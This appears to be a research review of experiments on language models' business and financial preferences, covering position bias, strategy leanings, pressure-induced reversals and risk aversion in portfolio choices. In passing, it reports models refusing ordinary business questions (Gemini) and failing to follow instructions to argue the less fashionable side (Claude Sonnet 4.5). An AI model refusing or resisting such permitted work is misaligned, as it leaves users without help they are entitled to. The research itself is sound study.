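Other experiments found larger effects of context. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* describes a pilot replication with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Specific details about the organization completely reversed GPT-4o's recommendation, and its share of direct answers rose from 72% to 98%. The pilot had only 240 runs across two models, four dilemmas and three kinds of prompt. About ten runs per combination is enough to detect a complete reversal but not to measure a small shift.

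Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, reports a similar pattern from a much larger experiment, in which Cody Collier asked 65 models everyday questions and collected 127,918 answers. The models tended to agree, and when told to avoid the obvious answer, they all switched to the same second choice. Specific details about the user's situation did change the advice.

These results are compatible with an 11% shift if some contexts were more relevant to the choice than others. Knowing that a firm is a start-up gives little reason for or against automating its accounts department. But a firm that makes the same product as its rivals, at a lower cost than any of them, has a good reason to compete on price. If including that description didn't change the model's answer, that would be much stronger evidence that the model wasn't using the details of the case.

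Giving the model a role may also have a larger effect than describing a client. Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, gave models standard questionnaires about business ethics and sustainable supply chains. They then asked the models to answer as employees of firms with one of four types of culture, such as one built on teamwork and trust or on achievement and performance, and the answers changed substantially. But an employee's answers are supposed to reflect the firm's culture, while a consultant may have good reason to disagree with it.

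### The difference between a leaning and a trade-off

The seven dilemmas show which of two strategies a model tends to pick, but they can't show a trade-off because the options are only names, with no attributes for the researcher to vary.

Suppose a model recommends differentiation in 90% of its answers, or log-odds of 2.2. A researcher would have to attach payoffs to the two strategies to measure that preference in dollars. The model might choose differentiation 90% of the time when both strategies yield the same profit, and 50% of the time when the low-cost strategy yields $4 million a year more. Each extra million would then lower the log-odds by 0.55, and the model would be treating differentiation as worth $4 million a year.

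Another model with the same 90% might switch for $1 million, and a third might switch only for $40 million. All three would give the same answers if asked only to choose between the two names, but a firm would get very different results depending on which model it delegated the decision to.

The money value is also a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the temperature setting as the 90% does.

A model could also choose a strategy because its name sounds better, rather than because of what the strategy involves. "Commoditization" is an unflattering name for selling a good standard product cheaply, and "augmentation" sounds kinder than "automation".

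Models have preferences between words even when nothing is at stake. Crow Tech asked 42 models to choose between two ordinary words, with no intended correct answer, and collected 48,316 answers. *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* reports that, on the simplest prompts, the models picked the word listed first 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% of the time after the words were swapped. These shares would be equal if only position mattered, and would add up to 100% if only the words mattered. They differ and add up to 135%, so both position and the words themselves affected the choices.

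A better version of the strategy test would describe what the firm would do, without the fashionable names. It would also use mirrored presentation and vary each option's costs and profits between menus. The researcher could then restore the names and measure how much extra profit the word "differentiation" alone is worth.

### Fashion or sound advice?

Romasanta and colleagues blame the training text. Words such as "differentiation" and "collaboration" have positive associations in modern business writing, and words such as "hierarchy" have negative ones. The researchers argue that models reproduce these associations and neglect older strategy theory, including Michael Porter's case for competing on low costs. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, makes a more general version of this argument, tracing both the strengths and the weaknesses of language models to their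 sensitivity to how often things appear in the training data.

This explanation fits some of the leanings better than others. Incremental innovation is hardly a buzzword, and business writers have praised disruption for decades. If fashion alone explained the answers, the models should have recommended radical innovation more often.

Some of the leanings may be good advice for a company about which the adviser knows little. Only one firm in a market can have the lowest costs, so a firm picked at random probably has a better chance of succeeding by being different. Most companies also intend to exist in ten years, which is a reason to favour the long term. In Collier's experiment, 98% of the answers that named a place to put $10,000 recommended an index fund, but many human advisers would recommend the same. Agreement between models can't show whether they have learned a fashion or a sensible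 rule of thumb, because the training text contains plenty of both.

Evidence on models' strategic ability doesn't settle the matter either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites research by Allen and McDonald in which models outperformed people in simplified strategy simulations with well-defined payoffs. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites the same research and another study as evidence that models can write coherent strategies but have trouble responding to competitors and finding a distinctive market position. Models may therefore be better at recommending differentiation than at working out how a particular firm should differentiate.

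The most useful cases are those in which the standard advice is wrong. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen summary, the models preferred the long term even when short-term measures may be critical for survival. This is the best evidence for the fashion explanation, because a sensible adviser would make an exception. The labels still leave some doubt. A company has to survive this year to have a long term, so choosing "long term" could be compatible with advising the firm to raise cash immediately. Options that described specific actions would remove the ambiguity.

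### Twenty management decisions under pressure

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements did use specific actions. He was interested in companies that buy a language model from a vendor and can't change its training. Vendors give their models further training, called alignment training, to encourage qualities such as safety and honesty. Park wanted to know whether models trained this way would still change their recommendations when the business situation changed.

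Park wrote 20 scenarios, each with two options, about physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, customers' autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In one scenario, tests at a food factory find contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. Option A is to continue production and monitor the levels, and option B is to halt production until the company finds the source. Park expected alignment training to favour option B in every scenario, and it was usually the more cautious option.

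Each scenario came in four versions. One added no pressure. In the others, shareholders were demanding immediate cost cuts, the company was probably months from bankruptcy, or competitors had already chosen option A and were gaining an advantage. Park told each model that it was a business advisor and should answer with a single letter. Park collected 50 answers to each version at a temperature of 1, for a total of 4,000 answers per model.

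The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, from before and after the vendor's instruction and alignment training. The main analysis excludes Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the questions.

The table shows the average share of answers favoring option B, calculated from his results for the individual scenarios. The last column shows the number of reversals, meaning cases in which a model chose B at least half the time without pressure and less than half the time with it.

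| Model | No added pressure | Shareholder pressure | Crisis | Competitors chose A | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 49% | 37% | 32% | 53% | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after training | 89% | 79% | 68% | 96% | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 74% | 64% | 84% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 1 of 60 |

Without pressure, GPT-5 mini always recommended requiring customers to opt in to automatic subscription renewals. Under each of the three pressures, it recommended keeping automatic renewal as the default at least 94% of the time. But it never reversed its advice on physical safety or honesty. Claude reversed its advice only on whether to make long-term contractors employees with benefits. When the company was close to bankruptcy, all 50 of Claude's answers advised against doing so.

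Without pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude both chose option B in all 50 answers to each scenario, so just repeating the scenarios would not have revealed this difference.

Park intended the sentence about competitors to push both versions of Llama towards option A, but on average they chose B more often. The trained version's share of B choices rose from 89% to 96%. In the contractor scenario, its support for giving contractors employee status rose from 74% to 96% when it was told that rivals had done the opposite.

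### How much the reversals can show

Park concludes that alignment training makes a model much less able to change its recommendation. He measures the required change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a model chooses B with probability p when there is no pressure, the smallest divergence that brings it to an even split is:

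−½ × ln[4p(1 − p)]

The threshold is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, because a model with a stronger initial leaning has to shift more to reverse its advice. Among the scenarios in which the trained Llama initially favoured B, it reversed its advice in two of the four with the lowest thresholds and in none of the nine with the highest.

Park suggests that firms could use the threshold to predict whether a model's advice will be flexible enough for them. His results for GPT-5 mini and Claude make that doubtful. Both started at 100% in every scenario, so they had the same thresholds, but one reversed its advice 15 times and the other only once. A firm would have to test a model under pressure to find out how readily it changes its advice.

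The comparison between the two Llamas has a different problem, because the untrained version started close to 50%, where a tiny change can count as a reversal. In a scenario about a promotion shortlist dominated by one demographic group, it chose B 26 times out of 50 without pressure and 24 times after learning what competitors had done. This counts as one of its 20 reversals, but chance could easily explain it.

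Measuring the changes in log-odds gives a different result. One scenario asked whether to keep a supplier whose working conditions were legal but below the company's own standards. In the crisis version, the trained Llama's support for switching suppliers fell from 80% to 44%, a drop of 1.6 in log-odds, while the untrained model's fell from 30% to 20%, a drop of 0.5. The crisis moved the trained model further than the untrained one in ten of the 13 scenarios where the trained model started below 100%.

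This doesn't prove that training made Llama more flexible, because a model that has learned to answer questions may respond more strongly to everything in the prompt, including the case for caution and the threat of bankruptcy. In a logit model, that would look like less noise. The results do show that training gave Llama a strong leaning towards option B, but they are much weaker evidence that training stopped Llama responding to context.

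Position bias adds some uncertainty because B was always the second option. If training also gave Llama a habit of answering "B", the results would overstate its caution. GPT-5 mini and Claude were not simply picking a letter, since GPT-5 mini switched almost entirely to A on automatic renewals and Claude switched on contractors. Presenting the options in both orders would have settled the question for all four models.

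### Pressure is not an instruction

Park's claim that companies face a problem that "better prompting cannot resolve" goes further than his experiment supports. Each pressure was a sentence or two about the company's situation, and none told the model what policy to follow. A model that keeps recommending a halt to production at a food factory with rising contamination is also not obviously failing, even if shareholders want lower costs.

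Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested what happens when a prompt does set out an organization's policy. Their method is closer to a choice experiment because the cases have attributes that vary. For 1,000 fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights, they recorded 45 features, such as delays and problems with legal counsel. They estimated how much weight the court and ten models gave each feature in their decisions. They then compared the models' weights with the court's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical priorities, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. The measure ignores the overall size of the weights, so it largely avoids the scale-noise problem.

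Without guidance, the similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that hardly moved in Park's experiment, scored −0.06. When the prompt explained which features the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators, Claude's similarity rose to about 0.63 and GPT-5.4 nano's to about 0.70.

The same approach mostly failed on a German dataset of consumer credit decisions. Explaining the lender's priorities brought all five models closer to its old policy, but none scored above 0.21, partly because the models did not adopt the weight the lender had given to characteristics such as sex and foreign-worker status. Weller and Barkett do not treat a closer match as an improvement, because the old decisions may have been discriminatory.

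Direct instructions also had mixed results in the pilot replication of the strategy study. When the prompt told models to argue for the less fashionable option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply 75% of the time and GPT-4o 27.5% of the time. Claude complied least often when told to argue for aggressive competition, and it continued to favour collaboration. Together with the court cases, these results suggest that a prompt can change a model's priorities fairly easily unless training has given the model a strong leaning, in which case the result depends much more on the vendor.

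### Ranking stakeholders without prices

Park also used the two Llama models to study whose interests a model puts first. In each of his eight business decisions, five groups made requests of the firm. When a firm had to reduce costs, for example, shareholders asked it to "cut costs aggressively to improve margins" and customers asked it to "maintain service quality". The model then ranked the groups.

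Before training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. In all eight decisions, shareholders lost priority while customers and employees gained it. Training mainly changed which groups were at the top and did little to make the rankings more equal overall.

Park didn't repeat the rankings under pressure, so they don't show whether a sentence about demanding shareholders would restore the old order. He converted the rankings into weights by giving five points for first place, down to one for last, and dividing by 15 so that the weights add up to 1. Shareholders' average weight fell from 0.28 to 0.20, while customers' rose from 0.21 to about 0.27.

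These numbers measure something different from the stakeholder weights in the simulated firm. The points system fixes the gap between first and second place in advance, however strongly the model favors the first-place group, and it limits each group's weight to at most one third.

The two methods also give different results for customers. The trained Llama puts them at the top in Park's rankings, but in Foster and Rawski's experiment, which used a Llama of the same size and generation, consumers had the lowest weight of the four groups. Differences between the questions could explain this without any change in the model's priorities. Park's customers made modest requests, such as uninterrupted service during a relocation, while his shareholders often made blunt ones. His questions also didn't mention what the customers' requests would cost, so the model could easily put customers first.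 In the simulated firm, helping consumers meant changing output, and the menu showed how that would affect profit.

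## Whether a model's output scores can be read as utilities

In the experiments on firms and strategy, researchers inferred a model's priorities from the options it picked. With an open-weight model, they can also see the output scores behind each pick. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster argue that these scores can serve as utilities, the numbers economists use to represent how much a chooser values each option. If they are right, researchers can read utilities from one run of a model instead of estimating them from many repeated choices.

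### From sampling to utility

Buchanan and Foster start from the sampling formula, which is the logit formula with every output score divided by the temperature. They prove that a different procedure gives exactly the same probabilities. Add a random shock to every output score, and pick the token with the highest total:

total for token i = score of i + temperature × shock

The shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the one that produces McFadden's logit model.

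The proof starts from a fixed shock for token i. The chance that a rival token j has a lower total is then exp(−t × exp[(score of j − score of i) / temperature]), where t is exp(−shock). Because the shocks are independent, multiplying these terms gives the chance that every rival has a lower total. Averaging over all possible shocks for token i gives 1/K, where K is the sum of exp[(score of j − score of i) / temperature] over all tokens, including i. This is the sampling formula rearranged. If A and B are the only tokens, A's score is 0.5 higher and the temperature is 1, then K for A is 1.61 and the probability of A is 62%.

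The second procedure is a random utility model whose systematic values are the output scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026) called this "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor" in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, their slides for an economics conference.

Researchers have to assume a distribution for the noise in human choices, but they know the distribution for a language model because the sampling software creates the noise.

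### What the proof leaves open

The proof works for any list of scores, whatever they measure. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) describes the same procedure as a general method for sampling from a set of probabilities. When a language model completes the sentence "The capital of France is", it gives "Paris" a higher score than "Lyon". The proof shows that this choice also fits a random utility model, but the language model is completing a factual statement, and its scores don't show which city it prefers.

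Within a single prompt, the scores also pass some tests of rationality automatically. They are numbers, so they always have a consistent order, and the odds between A and B depend only on the scores of A and B. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge this. Their evidence for a preference therefore has to come from comparing prompts, and to do that they need an assumption that the proof doesn't supply:

score = κ × value + constant

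The constant can differ between prompts, because it is the same for every token in a prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. But κ (kappa), which converts value into output score, has to be the same in every prompt. Otherwise a gap of 2 between the scores could mean a strong preference in one menu and a mild one in the next. The value also has to be a property of the portfolio, even though the model gives the score to the letter "A" in one particular text.

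κ may not be constant. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites an argument by the economist Nathaniel Wilcox that the precision of choices in a logit model isn't comparable across contexts unless the researcher rescales the values for each context. In Buchanan and Foster's appendix, replacing their main set of menus with randomly selected ones raised the estimate of κ by 7% to 47% across all seven open-weight models. The main set favours menus with large differences between the options, so the estimates may have risen because the scores level off when options are far apart. The ratio that measures risk aversion changed by at most 12%.

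Training can also affect the size of the gaps between scores. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compared two versions of Gemma 4 31B on maths problems. The version trained to follow instructions put nearly all its probability on one first token, yet it was about as likely to solve the problem when forced to start with another. The version without that training spread its probability more widely, and its less likely first tokens led to more mistakes. A large gap between two scores may therefore reflect how a developer trained the model rather than how much better one option is.

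### The portfolio task

Buchanan and Foster told each model that it had two options for its annual financial portfolio and should reply with A or B only. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected (average) return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary around that average. One example offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so that the next token would be the answer.

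Choosing between portfolios is a convenient task for measuring preferences because the right answer depends on how much risk the chooser will accept. The 170 portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Each open-weight model received 7,786 two-option prompts, and most pairs also appeared with the options in reverse order.

The twelve models were:

- open-weight: Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from Meta, Ministral 3 8B from Mistral, and Qwen3 8B and 14B from Alibaba
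- commercial: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from Google

For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the output scores for A and B directly. Anthropic and OpenAI do not provide the scores, so Buchanan and Foster asked those companies' models each question 20 to 50 times at a temperature of 1 and counted the answers. Google's service reported probabilities for the first token, which were enough for most of the tests.

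All twelve models answered without extended reasoning. Buchanan and Foster compare these answers to fast, intuitive human judgements and say they are measuring the default preference a model has before it reasons.

### Six tests of consistency

Before estimating any preference, Buchanan and Foster checked whether the choices were consistent enough to reflect one. They adapted six conditions from economic theory and scored each model from 0 to 1 on all of them.

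- Completeness is the share of probability that the model puts on A and B, as opposed to every other token.
- Reflexivity means treating identical options equally. The model chooses between two copies of the same portfolio, and the index is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)]. An even split scores 1, a 75–25 split scores 0.5, and always choosing the same label scores 0.
- Monotonicity means respecting dominance. If one portfolio has a higher return and less risk than the other, the model should give it the higher probability.
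- Transitivity means that a model which prefers portfolio a to b, and b to c, also prefers a to c. Each comparison is a separate prompt. Choosing at random would score 0.5.
- Continuity means that preferences change over along a path. Buchanan and Foster take a portfolio that the model ranks below some reference portfolio and turn it, step by step, into one that the model ranks above it. At some point on the way, the two should be equally attractive.
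- Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the test with a third portfolio that is worse than both A and B. If D is the size of the change in the log-odds between A and B, the index is 2 / [1 + exp(D)]. No change scores 1, and a change of 1 scores 0.54.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. These are the averages for the other four tests:

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
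|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
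| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The perfect scores on monotonicity show that the models can read the numbers and treat a higher return as better and more risk as worse. A simple rule could pass this test without trading return off against risk.

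The continuity scores are less informative. The index only checks that the model prefers the portfolio on the path to the reference portfolio at some step and prefers the reference at another, and the model already ranks one end of the path above the reference and the other below it. Buchanan and Foster take the scores as evidence that the models respond smoothly to gradual changes, but a model whose preference jumped from one extreme to the other halfway along the path would still score 1.

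Transitivity is a harder test, and the high scores are good evidence that the models rank portfolios consistently across separate prompts. The paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, but its table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. Sampling error could explain some of Haiku's inconsistencies, because Buchanan and Foster had only 25 answers to each of these menus, and a sample that small can easily reverse the order of two nearly tied portfolios. Still, both OpenAI models scored 1.000 with the same number of answers.

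The index also uses only the direction of each preference. A stricter version of transitivity requires the preference for a over c to be at least as strong as the stronger of the preferences for a over b and b over c. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that every model it studied failed this version on every dataset.

### Is the first token the answer?

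The completeness scores matter because the equivalence covers the model's whole vocabulary. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. Read literally, the theory implies that the model sometimes gets more utility from another token than from either portfolio. Formatting is a more likely explanation, as Buchanan and Foster mention that some models put an asterisk before a letter to make it bold.

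The scores for A and B can be badly misleading when a model would have started its answer with something else. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. On one set of technical questions, three small Qwen3 models did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. For these pairs, the scores almost always favoured whichever response came first. Comparing them gave a verdict that changed with the order of the responses 89.7% of the time. When the researchers instead let the model finish writing and used the verdict it reached, the verdict changed 47.5% of the time.

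That problem should be small for most models in the portfolio task, because they put nearly all their probability on A and B. But high completeness doesn't guarantee that the first letter matches the model's final answer. Villuri and colleagues also found that models sometimes began with one letter and then argued for the other. This happened on up to 5.5% of the pairs where the model began with a verdict, and it was no rarer in models that usually began with one. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already reported that, on multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities often misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write.

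### How often position decides

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity. Given two identical portfolios, they put more than 95% of the probability on the same label. Buchanan and Foster also tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that the bias mostly follows an option's position in the menu rather than its letter.

They argue in the main text that this has "no economic consequence" because the models are biased only when the portfolios are identical, and then either choice leads to the same result. It's true that the choice doesn't matter when the portfolios are identical, but their appendix shows that the models are also biased when the portfolios differ.

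The appendix reports how often an open-weight model chose the same position in both presentations of a menu, with menus sorted by how close the two portfolios were in value. When the model chose the same position both times, position decided the choice.

| Type of menu | Decided by position | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0% | 0% | 0% |
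| Higher return in exchange for more risk | 14% | 4% (Gemma 4) | 20% (Qwen3 8B) |
| Portfolios of about equal value to the model | 42% | 27% (Gemma 2) | 59% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each pooled figure covers 1,260 pairs of presentations. There is no such breakdown for the commercial models, which all scored below 0.1 on reflexivity.

The 42% figure is easier to excuse, because a model that values two portfolios about equally loses little by its own standards when it chooses by position. The 14% figure is more serious, because it comes from the ordinary trade-offs that people would want a financial adviser to weigh for them. The model probably valued the options in some of those menus about equally too, but an investor may clearly prefer one.

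Dividing the average position effect by κ, the change in log-odds from one extra percentage point of expected return, converts the effect into an equivalent difference in return. For Qwen3 14B, the position effect is 1.38 and κ is 0.63, so a portfolio in the favoured position could offer 2.2 percentage points less expected return than an equally risky alternative and still have an even chance of being chosen. Across the seven open-weight models, this figure ranges from 0.4 points for Gemma 4 to 4.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. A difference of two points a year would matter to investors and to fund companies that could pay to be listed first.

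Llama 3.1 8B has the best reflexivity score of the twelve models, but its output scores respond so weakly to everything that even a position effect worth 4.5 points of return produces only a slight lean towards one label. A reflexivity index near 1 can therefore mean either that position hardly matters or that the model is nearly indifferent between all the options.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets position bias more favourably, as a way of expressing indifference. On this view, a model that must name one option but has no strong preference gives a default letter. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000.

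Some of Buchanan and Foster's results fit that interpretation. A fixed bonus for position would be the same size on every menu. For Qwen3 14B, the bonus averages 1.38 on the main set of menus, but the model's reflexivity score implies a position effect of at least 7.7 when the portfolios are identical. The other six open-weight models all show the same pattern except Gemma 2. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, also reports that position bias in models used as judges is greatest when the candidates are close in quality.

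Presenting each menu in both its original and mirrored order can still correct a position bias that grows as the options approach a tie, because the options are equally close in both versions. But whether the model is indifferent or just favours a position, a user who asks once and receives "A" can't tell that the order of the options decided the answer.

The prompt's wording and layout also affect the bias. Presenting the same options in a compact format raised Ministral's reflexivity score from 0.088 to 0.725, and rephrasing the instructions with neutral synonyms lowered Gemma 2's from 0.797 to 0.173. A reflexivity score measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

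### Why failing independence is awkward

Independence of irrelevant alternatives matters more to this method than to most, because the logit model depends on it. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out a theorem by the psychologist Duncan Luce that applies when every option has some chance of being chosen. The logit formula can then describe choices from all menus with one fixed value per option if and only if the odds between any two options never depend on which other options are available.

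If adding a third portfolio changes the odds between A and B, no single set of values can explain the model's choices from both the pair and the trio. The sampling formula still holds within each prompt, but the assumption that a portfolio keeps the same value across menus fails. Without that assumption, the output score is not the portfolio's utility.

Other researchers have found the same failure outside economics. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about the importance of family. A model might put 84% on "very important" and 7% on "not very important", odds of 12 to 1. Removing the answer "not at all important", which the model rarely chose, could change the split to 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1.

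A likely cause is that the list of options is part of the text the model reads. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) compared three systems that sort texts into categories. Adding one category to the list typically moved the log-odds between the right answer and its closest rival by 0.7 to 1.1 in a small Qwen model that saw the whole list in its prompt. In a system that scored each category separately, the log-odds moved by no more than 0.03.

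The researchers also asked Jev, the commercial model they mainly studied, a separate yes-or-no question about each category. This removed nearly all the dependence on the menu, but Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. A similar approach for preferences would be to have a model rate portfolios one at a time, though rating one portfolio is a different task from choosing between two.

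The failure does not necessarily invalidate Buchanan and Foster's estimates of risk aversion. They used only two-option menus for these estimates, and they suggest that a third option changes the strength of a preference more than its direction. If a third option scales all the log-odds by the same factor, the estimated risk aversion will not change, but it could change otherwise. For example, suppose the log-odds of A over B are 2 in one menu and −2 in another, and a third option changes them to 1 and −1. All the preferences are then half as strong, which amounts to a smaller κ, and the model is still indifferent between the same portfolios.

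Suppose instead that the third option changes them to 1 and −3. If B is the safer portfolio in both menus, the model has become more cautious, and an estimate from pairs would wrongly predict its choices among three options. The independence index is the same in both examples because it uses only the size of each change. Buchanan and Foster could tell the two cases apart by estimating risk aversion again from the three-option menus. Until someone does, it is safest to read their estimates as describing how these models choose between two portfolios, although real investors usually choose from a longer list.

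### Comparing independence scores between models

By the index, Gemma 4 is the worst of the twelve models at ignoring an irrelevant option and Llama 3.1 8B is the best. But the index depends on κ, which is almost 40 times larger for Gemma 4, so the scale-noise problem applies here too. If two models reacted to the third option as though one of the original portfolios had gained a point of return, the model with the larger scores would get the lower index.

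To remove this effect, the next table shows each open-weight model's index converted back into a change in log-odds and divided by κ. The results are rough minimums, because averaging the index over many menus understates the average change.

| Model | Independence index | Change in log-odds | κ | Change in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
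| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.75 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.2 |

Gemma 4 now has the smallest change of the seven models, and Llama 3.1 8B has the second largest. The extra portfolio substantially affects all of them, but the published ranking mostly reflects the size of their scores.

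Buchanan and Foster also report that independence and reflexivity "covary strongly", and suggest that sensitivity to position makes a model sensitive to the rest of the menu. But across the twelve models in their results table, the correlation is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 has the second-best reflexivity score and one of the worst independence scores, while Gemini has a reflexivity of zero and does well on independence. Even a stronger correlation would not show that one failure causes the other, since both indices fall as κ rises.

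Dropping the logit model for a more flexible one may not solve the problem. Some random utility models let the odds between two options depend on what else is on the menu. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, tested whether the choices of two newer language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, could fit any random utility model. This condition is loose, because the choices only have to look like those of some population in which each member has a fixed ranking of the options, however much the rankings differ. Neither language model met it, although DeepSeek came closer.

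Chang and colleagues' finding is compatible with Buchanan and Foster's proof. The proof guarantees a random utility model for each prompt separately, whereas Chang and colleagues looked for a single model that would hold across menus.

### Would reasoning help?

Models that reason before answering may be more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and a different independence condition, for gambles. Models satisfied these conditions more often when they reasoned first. The researchers concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and did not estimate those models' preferences.

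That conclusion is much more negative than Buchanan and Foster's, probably partly because the tasks differ. Comparing two pairs of numbers in a fixed format is among the simplest economic choices.

Buchanan and Foster asked four of their open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and the position bias persisted. The position effect for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and for Qwen3 8B it switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. Reasoning also made three of the four models much more responsive to returns, so the raw numbers should increase somewhat. But the bias grew even after dividing by κ, rising for Llama from 4.5 points of expected return to about 14.

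These four are small models that were instructed to explain themselves, whereas Tak and colleagues attribute the improvement they found to models with a built-in reasoning mode. Nobody has yet run the portfolio tests on such a model. Doing so would require asking each question repeatedly and counting how often the model chose A or B, because the scores for A and B in a single run would reflect only one line of reasoning.

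## Risk aversion in twelve models, and how far wording moves it

Buchanan and Foster used their portfolio menus to estimate how risk-averse each of their twelve models is. For the seven open-weight models, they also checked how much the estimate changed when they reworded the questions.

### Estimating risk aversion

They assume that a model values a portfolio according to this formula:

V = μ − βR

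Here μ is the expected return and R is the raw second moment, the average of the squared return. R equals the squared standard deviation plus the squared expected return, so it can be calculated from the two numbers in the prompt. The formula comes from valuing a return of x at x − βx² and averaging over all possible returns. A positive β means risk aversion, a negative β means risk seeking, and if β is zero, only the expected return matters.

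With an open-weight model, the estimate comes from the gap between the output scores of the two options, after mirrored presentation has removed the average position effect:

score gap = κ × (difference in μ) − κβ × (difference in R)

Suppose two portfolios have the same second moment, but one has an expected return 4 points higher and scores 1.2 higher. Then κ is 0.3 per point. In another pair, the expected returns are equal, but one portfolio's second moment is 500 higher and its score is 0.6 lower. Then κβ is 0.0012, and dividing by κ gives a β of 0.004. Because β is a ratio, it avoids the scale-noise problem. In the real menus, return and risk both differ, so Buchanan and Foster separated their effects with a regression on up to 680 pairs of portfolios, leaving out pairs in which one portfolio was better on both.

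They showed each commercial model 400 pairs in both orders and collected 20 answers per pair in each order, or 16,000 answers per model. They then estimated β by maximum likelihood.

The formula values a return x at x − βx², which peaks at x = 1/(2β) and then falls. For the most risk-averse model the peak is at 44%, so the formula implies that this model would prefer a 44% return to a 60% return. The formula is best treated as an approximation for portfolios like those in the menus, whose expected returns never exceed 18%.

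### A choice between two portfolios

All twelve estimates of β are positive, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. For example, suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B has 12% with 30%. The second moments are 225 + 36 = 261 for A and 900 + 144 = 1,044 for B, so B has 6 points more return and a second moment that is 783 higher. The two are equally good when β is 6/783, or 0.0077, and a model with a higher β prefers A.

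The last column of the table shows how often each model is predicted to pick A at a temperature of 1 with no position bias. The shares for the commercial models are approximate because the paper gives their β to only three decimal places.

| Model | β | Preferred portfolio | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | A | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | A | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | A | 51% |
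| GPT-4o | 0.007 | B | 45% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | B | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | B | 41% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | B | 2% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | B | 24% |
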